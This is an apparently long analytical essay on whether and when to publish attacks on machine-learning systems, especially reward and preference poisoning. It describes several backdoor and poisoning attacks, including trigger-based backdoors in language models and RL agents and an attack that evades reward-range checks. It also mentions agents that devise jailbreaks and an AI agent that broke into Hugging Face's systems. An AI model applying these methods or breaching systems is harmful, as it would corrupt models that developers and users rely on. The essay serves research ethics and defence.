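Two of the statements describe precautions rather than reasons for publishing. *Distributed Denial of Science* kept its poisoned data behind a password and off the public internet. *ToxicRAG* plans to label its false documents as synthetic and publish the correct answers beside them. These steps limit the damage from the experiments and the released files, but they don't explain how anyone benefits from knowing the method.

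Only *Rapid Poison* reports a completed warning. Its researchers notified the parties they thought were directly affected and received approval to publish. None of the five reward and preference papers reports a warning, though a general learning rule has no owner to warn about an attack.

### Awareness

Authors most often argue that people can't defend against an attack they have never heard of. The argument is most convincing when the authors can name a false belief that their result corrects.

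Souly and colleagues tested a poisoning attack in a study that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Davies and Gal (2025), two of its co-authors, announced the study on 9 October 2025. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to make them produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

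Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. A developer who expected an attacker to need 0.1 percent would have prepared for roughly 156,000 documents of that length.

Anthropic's announcement acknowledges that the result could encourage people to try such attacks, and then gives four reasons for publishing anyway:

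- Poisoning somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards.
- Defenders should not be caught out by attacks they believed impossible, and they now know to look for a small, fixed number of samples.
- The number of documents was never the attacker's main difficulty. Getting any document into the training data was, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer.
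- An attack also has to survive later training and any defences aimed at it.

The second reason is the strongest, because the experiment supports it directly. The third is hard to reconcile with the same announcement's earlier claim that the finding makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers". Both can be partly true, since an attack that needs fewer pages helps people who can place a few hundred but not millions. If so, the result helps some attackers, and the case for publishing has to be that it helps defenders more.

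The first reason depends on when the attack takes place. It applies when a developer collects preference comparisons and checks them before using them, but not to the learner-adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues, where the attacker moves last. Authors therefore can't use Anthropic's argument for every kind of reward poisoning.

Raising awareness also becomes a weaker reason to publish once similar attacks are known. *RLHFPoison* (2023), which introduced the RankPoison attack, showed that an attacker could poison human preference data. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) still expressed the hope of raising awareness of a new type of attack, and it did report something new, since its attacker injects comparisons of its own. An author with a slightly more efficient version in 2026 would need to explain who still holds a false belief that the paper would correct, and what those people would then do differently.

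### Material for building defences

A second reason is that defenders need a precise description of an attack before they can design or test defenses against it. *FORGE* states that "countermeasure work requires a threat model".

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes its model of the attacker from four earlier works. Like the attacker studied by Rakhsha and colleagues, this one makes the smallest change to the rewards that leaves the target policy best by a fixed margin. Knowing this lets a defender reason backwards from the poisoned rewards.

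In the earlier example, action A truly gives 1 and action B gives 0.6. Suppose the attacker wants B to look better than A by 0.1. If the size of a change is measured by straight-line distance, the smallest change lowers A by 0.25 and raises B by 0.25, so the agent sees 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B. An agent that trusts these numbers picks B and actually earns 0.6.

A defender who knows the margin and how such attackers work can do better. If there was an attack, it lowered A's reward by some amount t and raised B's by the same amount, so the true rewards are 0.75 + t for A and 0.85 − t for B. The defender doesn't know t, but choosing each action half the time earns an average of 0.8 whatever t is, because t cancels out. The defender can guarantee this 0.8 only because they know the form of the attack.

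The same can happen within one research group. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang and colleagues built a defence on a result from their own attack paper, that each flipped label causes a fixed shift. The size of the shift doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage each comparison could do if somebody had flipped its label. The developer can then remove the most dangerous comparisons or give them less weight without knowing which labels are false, but loses some honest data by doing so.

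This reason justifies less than authors sometimes claim. The defender in the two-action example needed a mathematical description of the attacker and would have gained nothing from a finished tool. *FORGE* similarly describes the attack and reports a defence alongside it, but withholds the optimised attack material and the software that produces it.

### Finding the limits of attacks

Some papers also prove that certain attacks must fail. A developer can use such a result without waiting for someone to invent a defence. Zhang and colleagues wrote no ethics statement, but they open their conclusion with this guarantee for defenders and mention the fast attack after it.

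Yang and colleagues offer a guarantee against an attacker who can flip at most K labels. In their setting, each flip pushes the trained model some distance in some direction, and a successful attack has to cover a total distance L, give or take a tolerance. Suppose that no single flip can push further than 1. Five flips that all pointed the same way could then cover a distance of 5. Comparisons in a varied data set push in different directions, though, and partly cancel out. If μ measures how closely any two of them can line up, from 0 to 1, the attack must fail whenever

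(L − tolerance)² > K + μK(K − 1).

With K = 5 and μ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 5 + 0.2 × 5 × 4 = 9, so five flips can cover a distance of at most 3 beyond the tolerance. A more varied data set, with μ = 0.1, would lower this limit to about 2.6, so the formula also gives developers a reason to prefer comparisons that differ from one another.

To use the guarantee, the developer has to know L, which depends on the policy the attacker wants to impose. In practice, a developer would have to list the outcomes worth preventing and check each one. An attacker could run the same check to find targets the guarantee doesn't cover, although Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker may still be unable to achieve them.

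### Attackers would find it anyway

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) contains an unusually explicit version of this argument, though it describes a privacy attack rather than poisoning. Its author used AI agents to identify people in a data set of interviews that Anthropic had released. The tools were widely available and the method took no advanced skill, so the author thought it plausible that motivated attackers would discover it and might already be using it, in which case publication would add little to the danger.

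In *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), a security researcher known for breaking machine-learning defences, gives a real example of rediscovery. His team published a method for stealing part of a language model through its public interface, which worked on a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars. Another group independently found the same attack and published it a week later.

The case of two research groups working on the same problem is weak evidence that criminals would find an attack on their own, but it does show that a discovery may not stay private just because its first finder keeps quiet. The chance of rediscovery depends on the attack. Anyone who runs an online shop can think of faking clicks, but hardly anyone would stumble on a procedure for steering a Q-learning agent through its own value table, and few people could use one.

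But an attack that is easy to discover is usually easy to copy, so a detailed paper could pass it to many people who would never have looked for it. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* withholds its prompts, code and step-by-step techniques because the attack was so easy to carry out.

Souly and colleagues note in their ethics statement that the attacks they ran were already in the literature. This is a milder argument than a prediction about what criminals will discover, and it is easier to check, but it covers only the parts of a paper that repeat earlier work. Their new finding was how few poisoned documents an attack needs, which attackers could not have read elsewhere.

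*Homeopathic Learning* gives a better reason for publishing, because it would hold even if there were no attackers. The paper finds that diluting poisoned training data can strengthen its effect, and that this can also happen naturally. A developer who adds clean data to make a flawed data set safer needs to know that, whether or not an attacker caused the flaw.

### The attack is impractical today

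Authors often reassure readers that nobody could carry out the attack as described. Souly and colleagues note that they did not show an attack surviving realistic later training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *RLHFPoison* describes its attack as a worst case, in which the attacker can read the entire preference data set. It adds that the attack directly reaches only the reward model, which weakens the effect on the final system.

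This argument is strongest when researchers describe a weakness before anyone depends on the systems that have it, because developers can then fix the design while it is still easy to change. Carlini gives this reason for having freely published attacks on machine-learning models in 2018. Hardly anyone was using the models then, so beyond telling the models' developers and checking for errors, his team saw little benefit in warning anyone first. By 2024, models were in use everywhere, and he had become considerably more careful.

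An author's assurance that an attack is impractical can become outdated while the paper stays public. For example, an attack that needs the whole preference data set becomes practical once a developer trains on a public one. The assurance is more useful if the author names the obstacle, so that later readers can check whether it still exists.

The argument that an attack poses little practical danger is also hard to combine with the argument from awareness, since an author who wants defenders to act has to persuade them that the threat is real. Souly and colleagues make both arguments by separating two claims, that planting a simple backdoor takes fewer documents than people thought, and that nobody had yet shown that such a backdoor survives everything a company does to a model before release.

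### Secrecy does not protect

The last common reason is that keeping quiet about a weakness leaves people exposed to it. Carlini writes that "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken", and *Rapid Poison* calls openness about weaknesses in deployed safety systems essential for building stronger ones.

He doesn't apply it to everything, because he thinks the right moment to publish depends on whether anyone can repair the weakness. If a website's owner can end the danger by fixing a fault, the finder should wait for the fix. If someone broke a widely used encryption method, no repair would protect the files that other people had already copied. Waiting would only let more people rely on the broken method, so the finder should publish at once.

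In one of Carlini's own cases, secrecy worked. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' enrolment or even withdraw them from the university. The people who had built the system were long gone. A warning would have helped only attackers, because students had to use the system regardless and no other university was likely to adopt it. He therefore kept quiet for four years.

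One research team showed that for under $100 it could buy expired web domains that image data sets still pointed to, and put any pictures it liked there. The team first told the owners of the data sets, who added checks that the images had not changed. It then published its findings because no single owner could fix poisoning in general and other developers needed to know about it.

Reward poisoning attacks span the same range. A company that finds false votes in its own feedback channel can filter them out, so a researcher loses little by delaying publication to give it time. But nobody can recall a poisoned preference data set that thousands of people have downloaded, and another model may be trained on it each week that publication is delayed.

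Carlini also separates the reasons for publishing from the reasons for doing the work. He writes that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, and that he also thinks the work is important. Most ethics statements are less candid about motive. His motive doesn't affect whether publication does more good than harm, which depends on what readers can do with the paper.

### What authors wrote in 2020

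In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) looked at such statements on a larger scale. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to discuss the positive and negative outcomes of their work. The researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "attack", "poison" and "robust". Of the 154 papers they found, they kept the 91 about deliberate interference with a model, including defences against it.

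The four researchers drew up their categories while reading the conference's 16 spotlight papers, which all four then classified. Each of the other 75 papers had two readers, assigned at random from the four. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 91 papers, 88 had a statement, and the other three described their work as theoretical or as having no foreseeable consequences for society.

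| What the authors did in the statement | Papers, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Mainly restated conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Discussed any negative impact | 45 |
| Named a security risk, most often misuse of a published attack | 23 |
| Discussed the paper's limitations | 22 |
| Discussed the ethics of doing the research | 5 |
| Treated robustness as good in itself | 62 |
| Treated attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |

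About half the authors named no harm, although the conference had explicitly asked them to that year. Albert and colleagues conclude that most researchers in the field assume both that systems should resist attack whatever their purpose and that attackers are bad and defenders good. Their numbers support the first assumption better than the second. In 62 of the 88 statements, authors treated robustness as good in itself; in 11 they did not, and 15 were unclear. Authors portrayed attackers as bad in only 38 statements, rejected that view in 8, and took no position in 42.

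The study has other limits. The people who classified the statements also made the argument, and they built their categories from some of the same papers. Authors facing a new requirement may have written what they thought reviewers wanted, and Albert and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the statements reflecting what people believe. The figures also combine attack and defence papers, so they can't show how often attack papers discuss misuse.

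### When the attacker has a good cause

All the reasons above depend on the assumption that attackers are bad. Awareness, material for defences and proofs of failure are benefits only if the system deserves protection.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that attacks on some systems could serve the people those systems are used on. Their main example is facial recognition, which can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. A photographer could alter pictures of a demonstration so that software fails to recognise the faces. Someone refused credit could extract enough from a lender's model to see whether it takes race into account. Testing whether a photograph was in a company's training data could help a person decide whether to sue.

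Defences can then do harm. In one scenario from the paper, protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that can recognise masked faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to special glasses, and the state eventually identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead of their faces. Each improvement in robustness puts the protesters under closer surveillance.

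Albert, Penney and colleagues direct most of their recommendations at companies. They want vendors to refuse customers with poor human rights records and to avoid strengthening systems against people resisting abuse. They admit that similar voluntary measures have had limited success in restraining the spyware industry.

The same could apply to rewards. Suppose a video service that learns from viewing time keeps steering teenagers towards gambling, and a group of parents coordinates false feedback to stop it. By the definitions of reward poisoning, the parents are the attackers and the company is the victim.

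One reason authors give is that researchers can't control who uses a method. Albert, Delano and colleagues quote a group of authors who say that no technique for improving robustness can be confined to good applications, and the same holds for attack techniques. Albert, Delano and colleagues respond that machine learning is still not neutral, because it tends to favour those who already have the most data and computing power. That is a fair point about the field as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular attack paper would help protesters or fraudsters more.

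An author can also accept that some attacks are justified and still believe that robust systems do more good overall. Albert, Delano and colleagues allow for this position in their classification. Authors who hold it should say which systems their work would protect, since the judgement could differ between a medical device and a surveillance camera.

Reward poisoning raises a further difficulty because false rewards change the policy for everybody, while a mask worn against facial recognition hides only its wearer. The parents in the example would also alter what the service recommends to families who never agreed to take part. Many of the strongest attacks on rewards need access to the training process, which insiders and suppliers are far more likely to have than the people the system affects. The main exception is attacks through ordinary votes and prompts, like the one Hillel and colleagues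 tested.

Carlini wrote his essay in reply to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who had criticised him publicly. Zhao's group makes Glaze, a tool that artists use to add small distortions to their pictures so that a model trained on them performs badly. This reverses the usual roles, since the artists are interfering with someone else's training to protect their own work. Carlini and his co-authors showed that the distortions are fairly easy to remove.

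Carlini and his coauthors sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a fix. Carlini said they didn't wait because artists can't update pictures that other people have already copied. A company could download the pictures now and remove the protection once a method appeared, so each day of delay might lead more artists to trust a tool that would fail them.

This argument is strong in the case of artists who had not yet posted their work. Artists whose pictures were already online got little from the warning, and publication gave the method to any company that had not worked it out. Carlini regards that damage as already done, but he is right only if someone else would soon have found the method.

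## Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

An author can name a danger and a benefit in an ethics statement without showing which is larger. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare the two by listing the factors that determine how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a result and how much it helps people who want to prevent the misuse. They call the net effect the offence-defence balance of that knowledge.

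Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the dispute over OpenAI's decision to release its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Both sides were borrowing arguments from software security, and the two researchers doubted that those arguments applied to AI research. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could therefore still be worth publishing.

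### What attackers gain

A paper adds nothing for attackers who would have discovered its findings themselves or learned them from other attackers. Authors who make this argument tend to picture a very capable opponent, such as a government with its own AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should consider everyone who might misuse the result, because most of those people have far less skill and computing power than a government.

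Attackers also have to read the paper, understand it and put it to use. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment and much more knowledge. Most of the reward poisoning attacks described so far provide a method for choosing false rewards, but an attacker would still need to gain access to the system's rewards.

Research meant for defenders can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is Grover, a model built in 2019 to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When its makers used their own detector to screen out the Grover articles it caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A published filter for false votes would carry the same risk if attackers could test their votes against it before submitting them.

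### The "Goldilocks zone"

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. The made-up figures below illustrate the effect for three groups of 100 would-be attackers.

| Attackers | Could use the paper | Would have found the attack anyway | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 5 | 0 | 5 |
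| Competent programmers | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Experts | 95 | 80 | 15 |

The zone changes depending on what the authors publish. If they add working code that lets 50 beginners use the attack, the gain among beginners rises from 5 to 50. The experts gain almost nothing from the code because they could have written it from the paper. If the central idea is so original that none of the experts would have found it, their gain rises from 15 to 95 even without code. Releasing trained models mainly helps people who couldn't afford to train their own.

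An author has to say which attackers they have in mind, because a paper can help a large group with intermediate skills even if experts would find the attack anyway and beginners couldn't use it.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge. A paper can give them an idea for a defence or alert them to a danger, but the alert helps little if the danger was already obvious, as with fake clicks. Souly and colleagues reported a less obvious danger when they found that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe add that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may well make such discoveries themselves. Smaller developers probably have more to learn from a publication.

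The next consideration is how many more people will work on a solution because of the paper. Their work helps only if a good solution is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a fairly superficial change could remove the weakness, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detection is enough to stop or deter it. Any solution then has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can change the code for every visitor at once, but a solution that millions of people must adopt separately will spread slowly.

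A failure at any of these points can cancel the benefit. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone works on the problem and a 50 percent chance that they then find a fix, which the operators of half the affected systems adopt. On average, publication protects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the systems, and attackers can benefit before any of these steps happen.

### If someone else would publish it

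Authors sometimes argue that another group will soon publish the same attack, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe think neither point should affect the decision whether to publish. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose five groups are working on the same problem, and each has an even chance of finding a dangerous attack this year. One group finds it and keeps quiet, while the other four publish whatever they find. The chance that the attack comes out anyway is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, so the group can truthfully say its silence would achieve very little. Any of the five could say the same, but if they all agreed to withhold such attacks, none of them would release it.

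One objection is that an author controls only one of the five decisions. If the others will publish regardless, an author who keeps quiet loses the credit and delays the warning to defenders in exchange for a 6 percent chance of keeping the attack secret.

In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) gives two replies to the claim that if one researcher holds back, someone else will do the work anyway. The first is that others only "might do it with a certain likelihood", since discoveries aren't inevitable. He is right, but this changes little when the likelihood is 94 percent. The second is that people imitate both good and bad conduct, so one researcher's restraint encourages restraint in others. He cites studies of moral behaviour for this, but the extension to science is his own. It applies poorly to unpublished attacks, because colleagues can't imitate a decision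 not to publish if they never hear about it.

The field-wide question suits people who decide for many authors, such as conference organisers and research managers. A single author needs evidence about what other groups are doing. Carlini's team got such evidence only in hindsight, when another group published the same model-stealing attack a week later. A general feeling that the topic is popular is much weaker evidence.

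Shevlane and Dafoe also go too far in excluding earlier publications. Nobody can withdraw a theorem that has been public for years, and one could want the whole field to follow the rule "restate only what is already public." They have a better case against authors who call their own contribution too small to matter, because a series of small contributions can make an impractical attack practical. They recommend judging the line of research a paper belongs to rather than its present weaknesses. For example, critics of OpenAI's caution had pointed out that GPT-2's text was hard to steer and therefore of little use for propaganda, but research soon began to solve that problem.

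### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Software vulnerabilities are unusually well suited to disclosure. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the weakness completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers can also find a steady supply of vulnerabilities for themselves. Publication therefore helps defenders much more than it helps attackers, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.

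By contrast, one attack on physical locks had no cheap remedy. In 2003, a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. To prevent this, owners would have had to give up master keys, which are useful, and replace the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

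Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Much of their argument concerns AI that people use against other people. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. Reward poisoning targets an AI system, which its developer can change, so their pessimistic conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it.

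But the weakness lies in how these systems learn: they have to rely on their rewards, and no small edit to their code will change that. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) give further reasons why repairs to AI systems tend to be incomplete. Developers understand too little about how a model works to find the source of a fault, and it may be impossible to remove everything harmful that a model has learned from its data. People who have downloaded a model may never install the corrected version, and some will avoid it because safety updates often remove abilities they want. Seger and colleagues were discussing the release of whole models, which gives attackers more than a paper does, and they too call their conclusion tentative.

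The practical way to fix reward poisoning is often to secure how rewards reach the learner. A company could limit how much one account's votes count, or keep outsiders away from the code that calculates rewards. Such changes can protect one product, but the learning method remains just as vulnerable to poisoned rewards.

Researchers disagree about what to do when an attack has no fix. Hagendorff concludes that they should leave some work undone or unpublished, while Carlini's essay favoured publishing at once. They have different cases in mind. People can stop using a broken encryption method for new files, so a warning helps them even without a fix. One of Hagendorff's examples is software that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs. A warning about that software helps people less, because they can't change their faces.

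Publishing an attack does more to help defenders when those at risk can stop relying on the vulnerable system. A developer who learns that anonymous votes are easy to poison can stop training on them. Users of the finished model usually have no say in its training, so they benefit only if the developer acts.

### Two cases side by side

Two imagined papers make the factors easier to judge. The first proves a theorem about small decision problems, similar to the thresholds Zhang and colleagues proved for an agent that keeps a table of values. The second describes an attack on a commercial training service, in which anyone with an ordinary account can corrupt the models a company trains on its users' votes.

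| Factor | Theorem about small problems | Attack on a training service |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Evidence: related mathematics has been public since at least 2009 | Guess: some would, because many people probe a popular service |
| Could they use it? | Evidence: only with detailed knowledge of the environment | Guess: many could, if an account is enough |
| Is the paper sufficient by itself? | Evidence: no, it gives no access to anyone's rewards | Guess: nearly, if it describes every step |
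| Did defenders already know? | Evidence: they knew of the threat, and the theorem adds a proven limit | Guess: they knew that people fake votes, but not that this route works |
| How many will work on a fix? | Guess: a few academic groups | Guess: the company's staff, once they know |
| Does a fix exist? | Evidence: no attack works on this learner below the limit | Guess: filtering votes would help, but not completely |
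| Can the fix spread? | Guess: slowly, because each designer has to apply it | Evidence: a company can replace a model for all its users |

The case for publishing the theorem is good. Few attackers could use it, designers can apply the limit immediately, and the most important considerations rest on proofs or on the paper's own assumptions. The main doubt is whether other researchers will later use the theorem in a more practical attack, and any answer to that is a guess.

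For the service, six of the seven entries are guesses. Hillel and colleagues' experiments make the attack plausible, but they don't show how well a particular company screens its votes. The other entry is based on evidence from OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update, which shows how quickly a company can act for all its users once it notices a problem.

For this service, the balance depends mostly on whether an account really is enough to carry out the attack and whether filtering works. The company can find out both, but an outside author can at best estimate them. A detailed paper mainly helps attackers until the company has a fix, after which it could help other companies that collect votes in a similar way.

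Shevlane and Dafoe note that higher stakes magnify the effect of publishing, whether good or bad. A wrong judgement about the theorem would probably do little damage, but one about a service with millions of users could do a great deal, so an author should be much less willing to rely on guesses about the service.

### Hagendorff's criteria for "forbidden knowledge"

Hagendorff calls knowledge "forbidden" when people consider it too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He limits his discussion to knowledge that is dangerous because of what people could do with it, and proposes five criteria for reviewing it:

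- the magnitude of the possible harm, from minor damage to a few people up to major damage to whole societies
- how soon the harm could happen
- how easily people can get the knowledge and the necessary equipment
- how much skill they need
- whether anyone would notice the danger or the misuse

He also suggests asking how likely the harm is, whether it would be permanent, whether anyone could respond to it, whether investigators could trace its source, and whether the victims could get redress.

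Both approaches cover skill and access, but Hagendorff pays more attention to the harm itself. His extra questions are useful for reward poisoning, where the damage can be lasting and false votes are hard to trace. Shevlane and Dafoe say much more about defenders. None of Hagendorff's five main criteria covers whether publication would help anyone build a defence, so a reviewer who used only those five would have reasons to reject a paper and hardly any to accept it.

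The criteria can't produce a total score either. Hagendorff sorts his descriptions under "low" and "high", but "low" doesn't always mean less risk. A low magnitude of harm makes a paper safer, while a low skill requirement makes it more dangerous. Under ease of access, he lists commercially available technology as "low" and classified knowledge as "high", which seems reversed. The list works better as a set of prompts for discussion.

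The criteria suggest little cause for concern about the imagined theorem, because the harm is remote and the skill required is high. The attack on the training service raises concern on nearly all of them. Hagendorff also expects reviewers to have difficulty because scientists may play down the risks to get their work published. A reviewer can reduce that problem by asking the author for the evidence behind each answer.

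### AI systems that put papers to use

All these judgements assume that an attack requires a certain level of skill, and AI systems are changing that level. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) is an early example. AI-Guardian was a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Carlini decided how to attack it and had GPT-4 write all the code. The attack cut the defence's robustness from a claimed 98 percent to 8 percent.

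GPT-4 helped Carlini more with programming than with ideas. He had long experience of breaking such defences and was sure he could have written the code faster himself. Several early attempts failed because his ideas were wrong, even though GPT-4 implemented them as he had asked. The experiment showed that an expert could delegate the programming, but a beginner would still have lacked the ideas.

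Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents (models that run code and act on the results) could break such defences without an expert's direction. The best agent broke 21 percent of 51 real implementations. Another broke 75 percent of simplified teaching examples but only 13 percent of the real ones. Giving the agents the published paper that had already broken a defence did not significantly improve their success, so at that point an attack paper was of little use to someone who planned to give it to an AI system.

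By 2026 that had changed, at least for some attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to turn 30 papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, into working code. The agents took about 28 minutes per paper on average. They could consult the original code for 22 papers and had only the text for the other eight. On average, the attacks' success rates were within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones. That average understates the error because results that were too high cancelled out results that were too low, but the typical gap was still only 5.7 points.

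Jailbreaks are fairly easy to reproduce. They consist largely of prompts and short programs, and more than four-fifths of the code came from a library that all 30 attacks shared. Papers that require training a model are harder to reproduce. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four AI agents to reproduce the main results of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The table gives the best agent's success rate in each group.

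| What the papers' authors had released | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The groups contain different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole difference. The figures also understate what AI can do now, because the test did not include the strongest public models and the agents used on average only 29 percent of their computing budget in failed attempts. An attacker also doesn't need to match a published number. For some, a partly working attack would be enough, and on papers without a trained model, two of the agents got at least a partial result about two-thirds of the time.

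None of these experiments involved reward poisoning. An attack that requires training an agent probably resembles the *RECLAIM* papers more than the jailbreaks, but that is a guess. AI help with a paper also does not change the problem of access.

Authors should be especially careful when claiming that an attack is too weak or difficult to misuse. Happe and colleagues report that developers of AI hacking agents often make this claim about their prototypes, and that recent progress has weakened it. One such tool's success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025, so a published attack tool can become more dangerous without anyone improving the tool itself.

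### AI systems that devise attacks

AI also makes it easier to find attacks that nobody has published. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started with more than 30 published methods for attacking language models, then repeatedly proposed, tested and revised new ones. Against a model that screens messages for harmful content, the best existing method succeeded 48 percent of the time, and the best one the agents found succeeded 80 percent. Other methods they developed on unrelated models succeeded every time against a model trained to resist such attacks, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method. The agents needed full access to a model's internals, so the attacks don't directly threaten systems that keep those private.

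Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, with few new ideas. *Claudini* treats the results as a lower bound on what AI agents can do, and developers have since released stronger models.

These results support part of the argument that attackers would find an attack anyway. If an attack is a natural combination of existing ones, someone with a capable agent may need only time and computing power to find it. Agents running on Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 independently arrived at the same idea. But two runs with Claude against the message-screening model produced very different methods, so AI searches don't always find the same attack.

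*Claudini* uses the argument to defend releasing its attacks, saying that secrecy "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway". Its experiments partly undercut that defence. When the agents started with only one of the published methods, they did far worse, even though they could still search the internet. Claude's best score was 2.12 with one method and 0.12 with the full library, on an error measure where lower is better. The published attacks evidently helped a lot in finding new ones, so publishing another method may also help AI agents find attacks that its paper never describes.

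The Goldilocks zone figures can illustrate the combined effect. Suppose that, with AI assistance, 50 of the 100 beginners could use the paper and 10 would have found the attack without the paper. For competent programmers, the figures are 90 and 60, and for experts 98 and 95. Publication then enables 40 more beginners, 30 more programmers and 3 more experts to use the attack, compared with 5, 50 and 15 without AI assistance. These numbers are also invented, but they show how AI can make publication matter less to skilled attackers and more to unskilled ones. Since there are many more unskilled people, the total gain to attackers could rise even as the argument from rediscovery becomes stronger.

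Defenders benefit from the same tools. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, about 20 times the monthly average for 2025. Mozilla credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with 271 fixes in a single release. Even so, Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, partly because an AI system can produce in seconds a plausible but false bug report that may take a human expert hours to check. Safety restrictions can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's preferred commercial model refused to help investigate, so staff had to use an openly available one.

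The progress at Firefox may not carry over to reward poisoning. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by running the software, and an update removes it for everyone. An AI system could search millions of votes for suspicious patterns, but there is often no similar way to confirm that a particular vote is false.

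## Checking whether attack papers have improved defences

The claim that an attack will lead to stronger defences is a prediction that readers can check after a few years. A defence paper that cites the attack shows only that somebody took up the problem. For the prediction to come true, the defence must also withstand defence-aware attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. Somebody must also put the defence into use.

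A defence that meets all these conditions doesn't prove that publishing the attack was worthwhile, because defenders might have found the weakness anyway. If no defence meets them, publication hasn't yet produced the promised benefit. Three lines of research are far enough along to check: backdoors in reinforcement learning, poisoned rewards and preferences, and attacks on Go programs.

### Backdoors and the range of rewards

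In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues published TrojDRL, one of the first backdoor attacks on agents that learn to play video games. According to *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker occasionally adds a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of the screen, to what the agent sees during training. The agent then receives a reward of +1 if it takes the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it doesn't. The trained agent plays normally until the trigger appears.

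Rathbun and colleagues proved that fixed rewards like these can't work in every environment. Sometimes another action leads to genuine rewards that outweigh the bonus. In other cases, the agent takes a detour to collect the bonus more often, and its poor play could reveal the attack. Their attack, also called SleeperNets, calculates false rewards after an episode ends, based on what happened in it. They proved that this solves both problems under stated assumptions, and in experiments the attack worked at poisoning rates below 0.05 percent.

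But SleeperNets often needs very large false rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show why with an environment that offers a single choice. The good action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the attacker's target action ends the episode with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good action is worth

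0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99.

To cancel this, SleeperNets would give the agent a reward of −99 for the good action, although true rewards here are never below 0. In the video game Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the two older attacks gave false rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5.

A simple check can flag any reward outside the possible range without raising false alarms, because untampered rewards never leave that range. Many developers also clip rewards, cutting them off at fixed limits, usually to keep training stable. In the example, clipping limits the attacker's bonus to at most 1, against 99, so the attack fails. Forcing the agent to try the target action more often doesn't help the attacker, because the action still leads nowhere.

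The 2025 attack keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so the range check doesn't detect it. Besides changing rewards, the attacker falsifies the record of what the agent did, so that the target action gets credit for what the good action achieved. In the example, the target action appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100 and the good action 99.

### False security or a working defence?

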